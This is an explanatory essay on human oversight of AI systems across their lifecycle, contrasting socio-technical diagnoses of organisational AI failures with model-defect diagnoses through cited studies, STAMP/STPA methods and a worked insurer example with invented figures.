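# Human oversight across the AI system lifecycle, and why AI failures in organisations are often socio-technical

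## What do human oversight, lifecycle and socio-technical failure mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and customer-service departments use AI systems to score, sort, recommend and answer, and regulators often propose human oversight as a safeguard. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* that failures people usually treat as technical, such as wrong predictions or unexpected behaviour, frequently reflect "the absence of explicit, lifecycle-wide human oversight". On this view, nobody had settled who would interpret the model's outputs, who could challenge them, or what limits applied to their daily use.

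This claim is a premise of the paper, not a finding. It appears in the introduction, after the words "we argue" and with citations to earlier work. The study used diaries from one chatbot project and interviews with eight experts to look for recurring themes in how teams exercise oversight. It did not collect a set of failures and sort them by cause, so it cannot show how frequently AI failures are socio-technical. A reader could accept every theme it reports and still think that bad models cause most AI failures.

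### The application and its lifecycle

A model is the component that turns data into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. An AI application is the whole software system, including the model, that an organisation uses to support or automate its tasks. For example, a customer-support chatbot is an application that includes the language model, the company's manuals, the chat window and the rule for handing a customer over to a member of staff.

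Suksakul and colleagues include the word "socio-technical" in their definition of an AI application. If every AI application is a socio-technical system, then every failure of one is socio-technical in some sense, and the claim that AI failures are often socio-technical is true by definition. Testing the claim requires a narrower definition. A socio-technical failure is one that people, rules, incentives and technology produce together, and that no single component explains. The obvious alternative explanation is a model defect, which is a fault in the model or its data that makes the model's outputs wrong for its intended task.

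An AI system's lifecycle runs from the first idea until the organisation switches the system off. Suksakul and colleagues list its stages as problem formulation, design, development, deployment, monitoring, maintenance and further iteration. Retirement belongs on the list too, because few systems run for ever.

Suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot. In problem formulation, managers decide that customers wait too long for help, and that the chatbot should handle faulty routers but leave billing disputes to staff. In design, the team chooses which manuals the chatbot will draw on and when it will hand a customer over to a person. In development, engineers build it and test it on old enquiries. In deployment, the company opens it to customers. From then on, someone has to monitor it by reading samples of conversations and counting complaints, and maintain it by updating the stored answers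 when a new router comes out. At retirement, the company has to decide where customers will go for help and what to do with the records.

If the company neglects maintenance, the chatbot will suffer from drift, which is a change over time in data or conditions that makes a model less accurate than when its developers tested it. The software may be unchanged, but customers have bought new routers, so advice that was right in spring is wrong by autumn. The people who tested the chatbot before launch made no mistake, so even a very strict launch test cannot replace later monitoring.

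### Who oversees, and with what power

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

Oversight must be deliberate. A support agent who happens to spot a wrong answer helps the company, but the company has no oversight until it gives someone the duty of spotting errors and prepares them for it. That person is the overseer. The power to intervene matters just as much, so someone who can read a dashboard but change nothing is not an overseer.

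In one example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool searches head scans for bleeding. Emergency doctors use the tool to make a diagnosis, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for drift. The doctors are users and the other two are overseers. The distinction is not sharp, though, because Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report as an overseer working in real time.

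Writers differ over how much of the lifecycle human oversight should include. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on systems already in operation, on the grounds that a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues add two kinds of longer-running work. Developers may study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers may enforce legal and contractual duties. Suksakul and colleagues' claim makes sense only on this wider reading, because a human agent watching a chatbot's live answers cannot undo a decision made a year earlier to give it the wrong job.

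Overseers also need decision authority, the recognised power to approve, override, change or stop an AI system or its outputs. Overriding means replacing or disregarding a single output, which is a much smaller power than stopping the whole system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic problem halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Someone who can neither override outputs nor stop the system may still be able to escalate, which means passing the case or concern to a person with more knowledge or authority.

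People with expertise do not necessarily have authority. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

An intervention point is a defined moment, in the lifecycle or the daily workflow, when a person can change what the system does. The broadband company might have one at the sign-off before launch, one at the handover to staff and one at a monthly meeting about wrong answers. Someone can easily have authority over a system without a timely intervention point. For example, a head of support may have the authority to withdraw the chatbot but hear about its mistakes only in a quarterly report, while the agents who see the bad answers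 as they happen have no way to intervene.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The EU's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, which ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises, name three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

A human in the loop approves each output. For example, a support agent reads every reply a chatbot drafts before sending it. With a human on the loop, the chatbot replies by itself while the agent monitors the conversations and steps in when one goes wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg makes the same distinction between approving and monitoring. A human in command is further removed from individual outputs. This might be a manager who decides what the chatbot is for, reviews overall figures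 such as complaints per thousand conversations, and can take it out of service, perhaps without ever reading a conversation.

Any of these people can miss problems, even the approver, who sees the most. Approvers can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The EDPS points out that a decision made this way is in effect automated, even if a person pressed the button. An agent who monitors many conversations can miss the one that matters. A manager who reviews totals will learn of a problem only once it is common enough to change them, and so might never find out about a rare piece of dangerous advice about a power supply.

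The phrase "human-in-the-loop" also needs care because it has a broader and a narrower sense. Suksakul and colleagues use it for assigning people roles, authority and intervention points across the lifecycle, which would cover all three approaches. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use it for a person placed inside an otherwise automated process, sometimes only to approve what the computer has already decided. They warn that this role can amount to "a veneer of human oversight". A company can therefore have a human in the loop in the narrower sense while lacking nearly everything the broader sense includes.

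### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood also separate oversight from control, which many writers treat as synonyms. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. They define oversight as work done after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. A filter that stops the chatbot from promising refunds is control, and a monthly review of refund complaints is oversight. The two depend on each other, because a reviewer who finds a problem can prevent the next one only through some form of control.

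Manheim and Homewood's factory example shows that the line between oversight and control depends on where managers draw the system's boundary. A machine makes a product, and a human inspector rejects the faulty items. If the boundary includes only the machine, the inspector oversees the system from outside. If it includes both, the inspector is part of the system's control. Manheim and Homewood hold that the choice matters, even though the factory itself is the same, because it can affect how the organisation manages the system. It also affects how people explain an accident. If a faulty item reaches a customer, people using the first boundary would describe a bad machine and a lapse in oversight, while people using the second would describe a single system that failed to control its output.

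Standards writers have not adopted the distinction between control and oversight. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), uses "human oversight" to cover both human control and monitoring. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on their own terminology in the *AI trustworthiness framework* (BSI, 2026), a draft of which BSI made available in Britain on 30 July 2026. Gaube and colleagues also use the term broadly, counting halting or correcting a live output as oversight, where Manheim and Homewood would call it control. For explaining why AI fails in organisations, the broad usage is more practical because it covers both the people who could have stopped a bad output and those who could only have discovered it later. It still matters which of the two a particular overseer was able to do.

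### Where "socio-technical" comes from

The term "socio-technical" goes back to British coal mining. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, recounts its origin in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981). In 1949, productivity in the newly nationalised industry lagged behind mechanisation. Many miners were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20% among those who remained.

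Much of the mechanised work followed the "longwall" method, in which miners worked along a very long coal face, each man did one task, and supervisors coordinated the work. Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the effects in a 1951 paper. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a guide to that paper from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that the work was split across separate shifts and no person or team could see the whole of it. Morale fell, and the miners began blaming one another.

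Bamforth had found a different arrangement on a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where fairly independent groups in the Haighmoor seam exchanged roles and shifts and ran their own affairs with little supervision. Trist reports high productivity, few accidents and low absenteeism. The miners had recovered an older way of organising themselves while using more machinery than before, and Trist concluded that machinery does not determine how people must work with it. He proposed treating a work organisation as a socio-technical system, whose results depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other.

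The Haighmoor comparison is only suggestive evidence. Better roof control had made it possible to mine the seam on shorter faces, so both the technology and the organisation differed from those in the rest of the pit. Tavistock researchers, including Trist and Higgin, later applied the approach to pits in North West Durham, where they compared mining methods at several levels of mechanisation.

A socio-technical explanation of a failure includes the conditions people worked under, whereas a verdict of "human error" usually identifies the last person who could have prevented the failure, and the inquiry often ends there. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result, so letting a wrong category stand looked like the adviser's error. But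 the EDPS describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and says that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Replacing the adviser would have changed very little under those conditions. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

The socio-technical diagnosis also has a weakness, because it can fit any failure. Every organisation has busy staff and imperfect rules, so an investigator who looks for organisational causes will always find some. To make the diagnosis convincing, the investigator has to identify the task nobody was responsible for, the information that did not arrive or the power someone lacked, and give some reason to think that fixing that gap would have changed the result.

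### Three things people call "AI failure"

People use "AI failure" to mean a harmful outcome, a system that performs badly, or a project that its owners abandon. These three often occur together, but any can occur alone.

A harmful outcome is an injury to somebody, such as a lost benefit, a missed diagnosis or an unfair grade, and it can happen without a malfunction. Ofqual's algorithm standardised grades based partly on each school's past results, as its designers intended, and this could disadvantage students even if the code worked correctly.

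A system performs badly when its outputs are wrong or unreliable for its task, whether or not they harm anyone. The chatbot that Suksakul and colleagues studied performed badly at first. Its first prototype drew answers from manuals, which often differed from how frontline staff solved problems. The problem appeared in a proof of concept, where it could do little damage, and the team redesigned the chatbot around knowledge that people had written and structured for the purpose. More oversight is not always the right response to poor performance. The EDPS advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem and should stay out of production until the problem is fixed.

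Suksakul and colleagues shift between these two meanings in their claim. They begin with performance failures, such as incorrect predictions and instability, but the oversight they find missing concerns what people do with the outputs. Its absence could readily explain why a wrong prediction hurt someone. It is a weaker explanation of why the prediction was wrong, unless the cause was an earlier human decision, such as choosing an unsuitable task or using data that nobody had checked.

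A company may abandon an AI project that has neither harmed anyone nor performed badly. It can drop an accurate chatbot because it costs too much or because customers prefer the telephone. It can also drop one because an overseer saw a danger in time, in which case the oversight worked. The number of cancelled projects is therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems hurt people, and an even worse measure of whether anyone was overseeing them.

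## How does a socio-technical diagnosis differ from finding a model defect?

Two careful investigators can name different causes for the same AI failure. Suppose an insurer's model rejects a claim for storm damage that the policy covers. One investigator asks why the model got the claim wrong, while the other asks why nobody corrected the mistake before the customer had to pay for a new roof.

### Looking for a fault in the model

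The first investigator starts by comparing the model's outputs with the truth. She might take a sample of recent claims, ask experienced assessors to decide each one again, and count how many of the rejected claims they would have paid. Then she looks for a pattern in the errors. If most involve storm damage, she checks whether the training data has missing or mislabelled storm claims, and whether the model relies on a detail that only happened to coincide with rejection in past claims. She also checks for drift, since the insurer may have changed its storm cover after launch. Engineers then repair the data or retrain the model, test the new version on claims it has not processed before, and release it.

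Some organisations do much of this routinely. *Toward Sociotechnical AI* (Dobbe and Wolters, 2024) studies two Dutch banks, one of which uses models to help its analysts find money laundering. At that bank, a second data scientist checks every piece of code, and a separate team validates each model before launch. Every month, data scientists compare the live model's performance with its performance in training and check whether the input data have shifted.

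The other bank used a model to choose which customers to email about investing. The first live version relied too heavily on one feature of the data. Nobody noticed before launch because the developers had only a year and a half of data and used most of it for training, so the test set lacked the exceptional cases. This was an ordinary model defect, and the engineer who led the project thought more test data could have exposed it earlier.

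The procedure works only if the investigator knows the right answers. If the insurer treats its assessors' past decisions as the right answers, a model that copies those decisions, mistakes included, will get a perfect score. A wrong rejection will also appear correct in the records if the customer never appeals.

A model can also pass its tests but be useless to the people who receive its outputs. The bank that was screening for money laundering launched one new model without testing it inside the case management system its analysts used. When the first alerts arrived, some contained no transactions, and analysts could not see some of the features behind the alerts in the customer's account.

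### Mapping who controlled what

The second investigator needs a way to map the organisation around the model. The best-known method is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that traditional safety engineering looks for chains of component failures, which suits software badly. Software does not wear out, and it usually causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem, where losses happen because nothing kept the system within safe limits.

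The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention them, so an investigator who looked only for a broken part would have had trouble finding one.

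STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person or a program, makes decisions about a process. It changes the process through control actions and receives information about it as feedback. The controller also has a picture of the process, which can be wrong. This picture is called the process model, or the mental model if the controller is human.

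At the insurer, a claims reviewer is one controller. Her control action is to reverse a rejection, and her feedback is the claim file and whatever reason the software gives. If she wrongly believes that the software has already checked the policy wording, she can let a bad rejection through even while following her instructions exactly.

The head of claims sits above her and decides how many rejections go to review, how long reviewers get for each, and whether their decisions are final. He works from a monthly report, and if it shows only average handling times, he may believe that review catches most mistakes when it catches few. Leveson and Thomas point out that just drawing such a structure can reveal controllers who lack the feedback they need to make safe decisions, and people who receive feedback but cannot act on it.

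The analyst then examines each control action. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways one can be unsafe:

- **Nobody takes an action that safety requires.** The reviewer leaves a wrong rejection in place.
- **Someone takes an unsafe action.** The reviewer reverses a correct rejection, and the insurer pays a fraudulent claim.
- **The action comes too early or too late.** The reversal arrives after the customer has taken out a loan for the repairs.
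- **The action stops too soon or goes on too long.** The head of claims suspends automatic rejections after a fault, then lifts the suspension before engineers have fixed it.

The next step is to explain why a controller might act this way. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives possible reasons, including late or missing feedback, a wrong process model and conflicting commands from another controller. A correct decision can also fail to reach the process, for example if the reviewer marks a claim for payment and the payments system ignores the mark.

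Leveson places causes on three levels. The lowest is what happened, here an unpaid claim. The next is the conditions that let it happen, such as a reviewer missing the error. The highest is why those conditions existed, which might be production pressure or poor reporting. She thinks work on the highest level prevents the most losses, because the same weaknesses contribute to many different accidents.

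Engineers apply STAMP through two main methods. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is for analysing past accidents. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is mainly for analysing hazards before accidents happen. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting STPA early in a product's life but notes that it also helps with systems already in use.

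A systems diagnosis can still end in a technical repair. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The pedals broke because pilots braked longer and harder in the simulator. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator did not reproduce that cue. The best remedy was to change the software. Someone looking at components might have bought stronger pedals or blamed the pilots.

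### System safety in two banks

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier chapter by Dobbe, applies Leveson's ideas to AI. Dobbe and Wolters then looked for weaknesses in organisations' AI systems. They collected 24 vulnerabilities, meaning shortcomings that could lead to a hazard, from earlier research and grouped them under eight headings. They then interviewed 18 people, eleven from the two banks or an outside machine-learning firm and seven from regulators and civil society organisations.

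A search for model defects deals directly with one of the eight headings, machine error, and with part of another, change over time. The rest concern what surrounds the model:

- **Misspecification.** The developers leave part of the real task out of the design. At the money-laundering bank, data scientists described the model's features in such technical language that the analysts had to write their own translation.
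- **Interpretation.** People misread outputs or lean on them too much. The employee who checked the marketing model's choices received little more than a list of customer numbers, and said he lacked the tools to check them properly.
- **Performative behaviour.** A prediction changes the behaviour of the people it concerns, as when money launderers learn what triggers an alert.
- **Adaptation.** Users work around a system or use it for something else.
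- **Downstream impact.** Other departments reuse an output, errors included.
- **Accountability.** Nobody has a clear duty to answer for the result. The marketing bank had never officially defined who was responsible for the model and its outputs.

Change over time was also partly an organisational problem. At the bank in the money-laundering case, a new version of a model had to pass several governance checks, but the IT department could change the underlying data without comparable checks. The data scientists therefore had to keep asking what had changed. In Leveson's terms, they controlled the model but depended on informal feedback about its inputs.

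A machine-learning engineer at that bank told the researchers that with a badly designed decision process, "a very good model can lead to terrible outcomes". Dobbe and Wolters mapped weaknesses that could lead to such outcomes, but they did not count harms, so we can't tell from their study how often this happened. Both banks were in a cautious, heavily regulated industry, and the interviews took place before the rise of generative AI. They also drew up ten guidelines, such as having a mixed team set the system's boundaries at the start, but have not tested them.

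### Five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains why capable engineers look no further than the model, and blames a habit that makes computer science productive. Students learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. This lets them reuse the same method for loans, hiring and bail, but it also removes the context that determines whether an outcome is fair. The paper names five traps that result from this habit.

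The **framing trap** is to leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. Some courts give judges a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. The tool's developers might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level if courts use particular thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and if they depart from them in a biased way, the guarantee may not hold even if the developers' calculation is correct.

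The **portability trap** means moving a tool to a setting it does not suit. Our insurer would make this mistake if it used its home-insurance model for travel claims because both involve approving or rejecting claims.

The **formalism trap** means replacing a disputed idea with a formula. When journalists at ProPublica showed that a criminal risk score called COMPAS had different error rates for different groups, its maker replied that the score was equally accurate across groups. Mathematics alone cannot settle which measure of fairness should count. This trap is especially a problem for the first investigator, who begins by comparing outputs with a truth that everyone accepts.

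The **ripple effect trap** is forgetting that a tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it. The **solutionism trap** is assuming that the answer must be technology.

The traps can help an investigator decide what to ask, such as whether the people who tested a model included its users, but they are not evidence about any particular failure. Dobbe and Wolters note that Selbst and colleagues give only high-level advice, without empirical grounding. Selbst and colleagues admit that including everyone who touches a system would defeat the purpose of abstraction, and suggest including at least one technical and one social element.

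### The insurer's errors in numbers

A simple calculation shows how the two diagnoses fit together. All the figures are invented. The insurer's model handles N = 20,000 claims a month and wrongly rejects e = 2% of them, which is 400. Let r be the share of these errors that reach a reviewer, d the share of those that the reviewer detects, and a the share of detected errors that somebody actually reverses. Then:

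Uncorrected errors = N·e·(1 − r·d·a)

Suppose r = 0.5, d = 0.6 and a = 0.5. Of the 400 wrongly rejected claims, 200 reach a reviewer, who detects 120. Only 60 are reversed, so 340 customers don't get the money the insurer owes them. The insurer could halve the model's error rate, or it could leave the model alone and raise r to 0.9, d to 0.7 and a to 0.95.

| | Wrong rejections | Reach a reviewer | Detected | Reversed | Uncorrected |
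|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 200 | 120 | 60 | 340 |
| Better model | 200 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 170 |
| Better review | 400 | 360 | 252 | 239 | 161 |
| Both | 200 | 180 | 126 | 120 | 80 |

Either change removes about half the harm. The difference between 170 and 161 is too small to matter, since slightly different inputs would reverse it. An organisation would probably choose which change to make first based on cost.

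Of the 340 uncorrected errors in the starting figures, 200 never reached a reviewer, 80 reached a reviewer who missed them, and 60 were spotted by a reviewer but never reversed. Those 60 are the clearest sign of missing authority, and more training in spotting errors would not help the customers they affected.

The three shares multiply, so improving only one can have little effect. Raising d alone from 0.6 to 0.7 would cut uncorrected errors only from 340 to 330, because half the errors would still never reach a reviewer and half the detected ones would still go uncorrected.

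The shares also affect one another, which the formula does not show. Suppose the model rejects 3,000 claims a month and the insurer does not know which 400 are wrong. If it picks rejections at random, it must review 1,500 to reach half the errors and 2,700 to reach 90%. Moving from 1,500 reviews to 2,700 with the same staff would leave reviewers little more than half as long for each claim. If that cut detection from 0.6 to 0.33, they would detect about as many errors as before. Detection might also fall if a is low, since reviewers may stop looking hard for mistakes that their managers rarely let them correct.

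Improving the model could also affect detection. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated good experiences with an AI system can make people rely on it more than they should, and that some failures weaken the mechanisms that would have caught them. It is a perspective article and does not measure how common this is. But if halving the insurer's error rate made reviewers less watchful and d fell to 0.4, 180 errors would go uncorrected instead of 170.

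The formula also leaves out correct rejections that reviewers wrongly overturn. A reviewer who overturned every rejection would score perfectly on d and a while paying every fraudulent claim. Anyone judging a review team by these numbers should count both kinds of mistake.

### The counterfactual test

To tell the two diagnoses apart, an investigator can change the organisation while holding the model fixed, then change the model while holding the organisation fixed, and check whether the harm falls in each case. If only one change reduces the harm, the investigator has a good reason to prefer the corresponding diagnosis. If both do, the failure has both causes.

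At the insurer, both changes help. When a customer missed out because a reviewer overlooked the error, either a correct output or a successful review would have prevented the harm. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, describes accidents in general this way, as the product of several factors that are each necessary but sufficient only together.

Turning the results into percentages of blame would be a mistake, because the two fixes prevent some of the same errors. Better review alone prevents about 179 of the 340 uncorrected errors, and the better model alone prevents 170. These add up to 349, which is more than the total, but doing both prevents only about 260.

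The test can also favour a technical fix over an organisational one, or the reverse. Suppose the claims software drops the customer's photographs, so neither the model nor the reviewer receives them. Giving the reviewer more time and final authority would achieve little, and the insurer should repair the data. If instead 2% is the lowest error rate any available model can reach, the insurer can reduce the harm only by improving review or using the model for fewer tasks.

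The investigator has to restrict the test to changes that were realistic at the time. A perfect model would have prevented every wrong rejection, and so would perfect review, so a test that allowed perfection would always blame both. Not using the model is also an organisational change that would have removed every model error. It might have been the right decision, but to show that, the investigator would have to establish what would have replaced the model and how many claims the replacement would have got wrong.

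The half of the test that changes the model is easier to run. Engineers can put last month's claims through a new version and count the errors. To test the organisation, the insurer would have to give reviewers the same claims with more time or more authority. Reviewers who know they are in a trial may also be unusually careful.

### Can "socio-technical" explain anything?

The criticism that a socio-technical diagnosis can fit any failure applies especially to STAMP, which, according to Leveson and Thomas, leaves out no causes. Slides hosted by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, suggest judging an accident model instead by whether it gives the most useful explanation for preventing accidents.

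That reply is fair, but someone still has to show that the framework is useful. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and more, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident the analysts had not heard about. This would be impressive evidence, but their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details, and eight years later Leveson herself wrote that scientific evaluations were only beginning. A longer list of scenarios is also more likely to contain the right one, so a good comparison would have to count false alarms.

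The interviews by Dobbe and Wolters show how easily a broad framework can be made to fit evidence that seems to count against it. People at the banks hardly mentioned performative behaviour. Dobbe and Wolters acknowledge that it may have mattered less there, or that people may have been unaware of it, but they later list it among the banks' blind spots. No interview could count against a problem's importance if researchers treat it as overlooked whenever people don't mention it.

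A diagnosis is much easier to refute when the investigator names a specific gap. If the diagnosis is that reviewers found the errors but had no power to reverse them, the insurer's records should contain many detected errors and few reversals. If the records show that managers acted on 95% of what reviewers found, the diagnosis is wrong, and the investigator should look at referral, detection or the model. In my view this mostly answers the objection, though only for investigators willing to make a claim that measurement could disprove.

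### Hindsight and interest

The other objection is that a "root cause" depends on who is looking, and when. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, notes that people typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents in large, complex systems to human error. That figure reflects investigators' conclusions, not whether they were right. After an accident, everyone knows which warning mattered, but at the time the reviewer had a queue of claims that all looked much alike.

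MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns of "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that one cause explains an accident and that removing it restores control. Investigators who hold this belief tend to settle on an operator's mistake or a technical fault, and the organisation keeps having the same accident. Hindsight can distort a socio-technical diagnosis just as badly. After a storm claim has gone wrong, the lack of a special check on storm claims looks like an obvious gap, even if nobody had a reason to add one before.

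The interests of whoever makes the diagnosis matter because each diagnosis places responsibility on a different party. Thomas (2015) asks trainees what they would change if they blamed an accident on a baggage handler, and what they think the manufacturer changed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that the car industry once blamed crashes on reckless driving, which drew attention away from the design of cars. An AI developer can likewise blame careless users, and a deployer can blame the model it bought. But a socio-technical diagnosis places responsibility on the whole system, so a developer with a faulty model may welcome it too, especially if most of that system belongs to the customer.

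Interested parties can also withhold the evidence. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that denies an AI incident can block or delay the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need.

Leveson introduced STAMP to make accident explanations less subjective and move them beyond blame. An analyst must still use judgement to decide where the system ends. An insurer can reduce the influence of hindsight by drawing its control structure before anything goes wrong and recording referrals, detections and reversals every month. An investigator can then compare what happened with the insurer's plan, and both the developer and the insurer can check the figures.

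## Which human decisions does each stage of the lifecycle need?

An insurer that draws its control structure in advance will find that many important decisions come long before a reviewer opens a claim. Someone has to choose what the system is for, whose knowledge it will use and how accurate it must be at launch. If nobody makes such a decision deliberately, an engineer often makes it by accident, perhaps by leaving a default setting in place, and months later the consequences can look like a fault in the model.

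Organisations divide authority differently, so the third column of this table is only a suggestion.

| Stage | Decision | Who needs authority | Record | What its absence looks like later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | What should improve, and does it need AI? | A manager senior to every group the target affects | The target, the alternatives and the reasons | A model that makes no difference |
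| Design | Whose knowledge counts as correct, and which cases go to a person? | The head of the work the system supports | Approved sources and handover rules | Confident wrong answers |
| Development | Which data and which errors are acceptable? | Developers jointly with domain experts | Data description, model description, test results | A biased or unreliable model |
| Deployment | Is it good enough to launch, and for whom? | Someone free to refuse | A threshold that predates the test, and the result | An inaccurate model |
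| Monitoring | Who watches, and what triggers action? | A named owner who can suspend the system | A log of checks and alerts | A sudden loss of accuracy |
| Maintenance | Can this change go live, and who must relearn what? | The owner, with the engineers | Changes, new thresholds, training dates | A bad update |
| Retirement | When does it stop, and what replaces it? | The manager who pays for it | A review date and a list of dependent systems | An outdated model |

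Some published lifecycles leave out stages where these decisions are needed. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) compares several. The US General Services Administration's version ends at deployment, while the one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, continues through monitoring to retirement. A team that strictly followed the General Services Administration's version would have no stage for deciding who monitors the system or when to switch it off.

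### Choosing what to improve

Problem formulation should include the option of not using AI. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* points out that a health service may not need a new AI system if a conventional solution works better or there is no problem to fix.

If the organisation goes ahead, someone has to choose a target. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) describes four years at a multinational fashion company, called Weave in the paper, where the same AI developers succeeded at this once and failed once. The developers belonged to a separate unit under the chief operating officer, so they could not order people elsewhere in the company to explain their own work.

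The successful project, on stock allocation, began in May 2020. Each week Weave sent out about 5,000 products, and ten allocators decided how much each of some 180 stores would get. All ten reported to one manager, who told them to make time for the developers. They all complained that their software's sales forecasts were poor, so they often overrode the forecasts. The developers built a better forecasting model and kept the familiar screens. Allocation decisions improved in a trial in summer 2021, and by early 2022 every allocator had the tool.

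In July 2021 the developers started working on staffing. Executives wanted to improve "retail productivity", the ratio of sales to payroll costs. The developers picked nine store managers to interview but, after going through layers of regional and district managers, reached only five. They found that three groups wanted different things. The finance team wanted payroll to stay below a set percentage of sales, and district managers wanted staffing to match the number of customers coming in. Store managers cared most about keeping their experienced staff happy, so they gave those staff 40 hours a week even though the contracts allowed as few as 30.

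Finance had already given store managers a spreadsheet that capped the hours they could schedule. One manager admitted to changing the inputs until the spreadsheet showed the right percentage. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when it allowed 1,814.

Under pressure to deliver something, the developers chose the finance team's target, "rather arbitrarily" in the researchers' words, mainly because that team had been most involved. In a 20-store trial, the tool had no effect on revenue or costs compared with a control group, and store managers seemed to ignore it. Weave scrapped it in November 2023 and began looking at outside vendors' software. The same three groups would still have disagreed over a vendor's model, although anyone who saw only the trial results might have agreed that Weave needed a better one.

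This comparison is closer to a counterfactual test than most case studies are. The same developers worked on both projects and the later one failed, so inexperience is a poor explanation. But the projects differed in other ways. A sales forecast can be checked against actual sales, whereas people can reasonably disagree about what makes a good staff rota. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference in outcome to three factors: whether one group clearly controls the task, whether the task is central to its members' jobs, and whether they all do it in much the same way. All three favoured the stock project, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

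In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025), Karunakaran suggests that managers require experts to answer developers' emails within a set time, appoint go-betweens, or shrink a stalled project, for instance to the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores. Faster replies would have given Weave's developers more interviews, but only a manager senior to both finance and the stores could have decided whether to put payroll or morale first.

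Experts may also have good reasons to hold back their help. By December 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. The researchers connect this cut with the success of the tool those allocators had helped to build. Helping also takes time. In *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them*, Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg (2026) studied two US organisations over two years and found that experts had to fit experiments with generative AI around demanding jobs. The three researchers say this hidden burden can break ambitious projects.

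### Deciding whose knowledge counts

In the chatbot project that Suksakul and colleagues studied, the design question was what to do when the manuals and the support staff gave different answers. A software company wanted faster and more accurate help for its customers, and one AI engineer coordinated the managers, support staff and software engineers. The first prototype used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages, here from manuals in two languages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Its answers often differed from what support staff did.

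A tester might have found little wrong with those answers when comparing them with the manuals, but would have called the chatbot inaccurate when comparing them with the staff's practice. The tester might then have asked for a stronger language model, but that model could simply have followed the manuals more faithfully.

The rebuilt chatbot classifies the customer's problem, asks about anything unclear, collects missing details and selects a procedure that people wrote in advance, so the language model has much less freedom to compose an answer. Support staff can intervene by updating the topics through a web page, where they can also record unresolved questions and track gaps in coverage.

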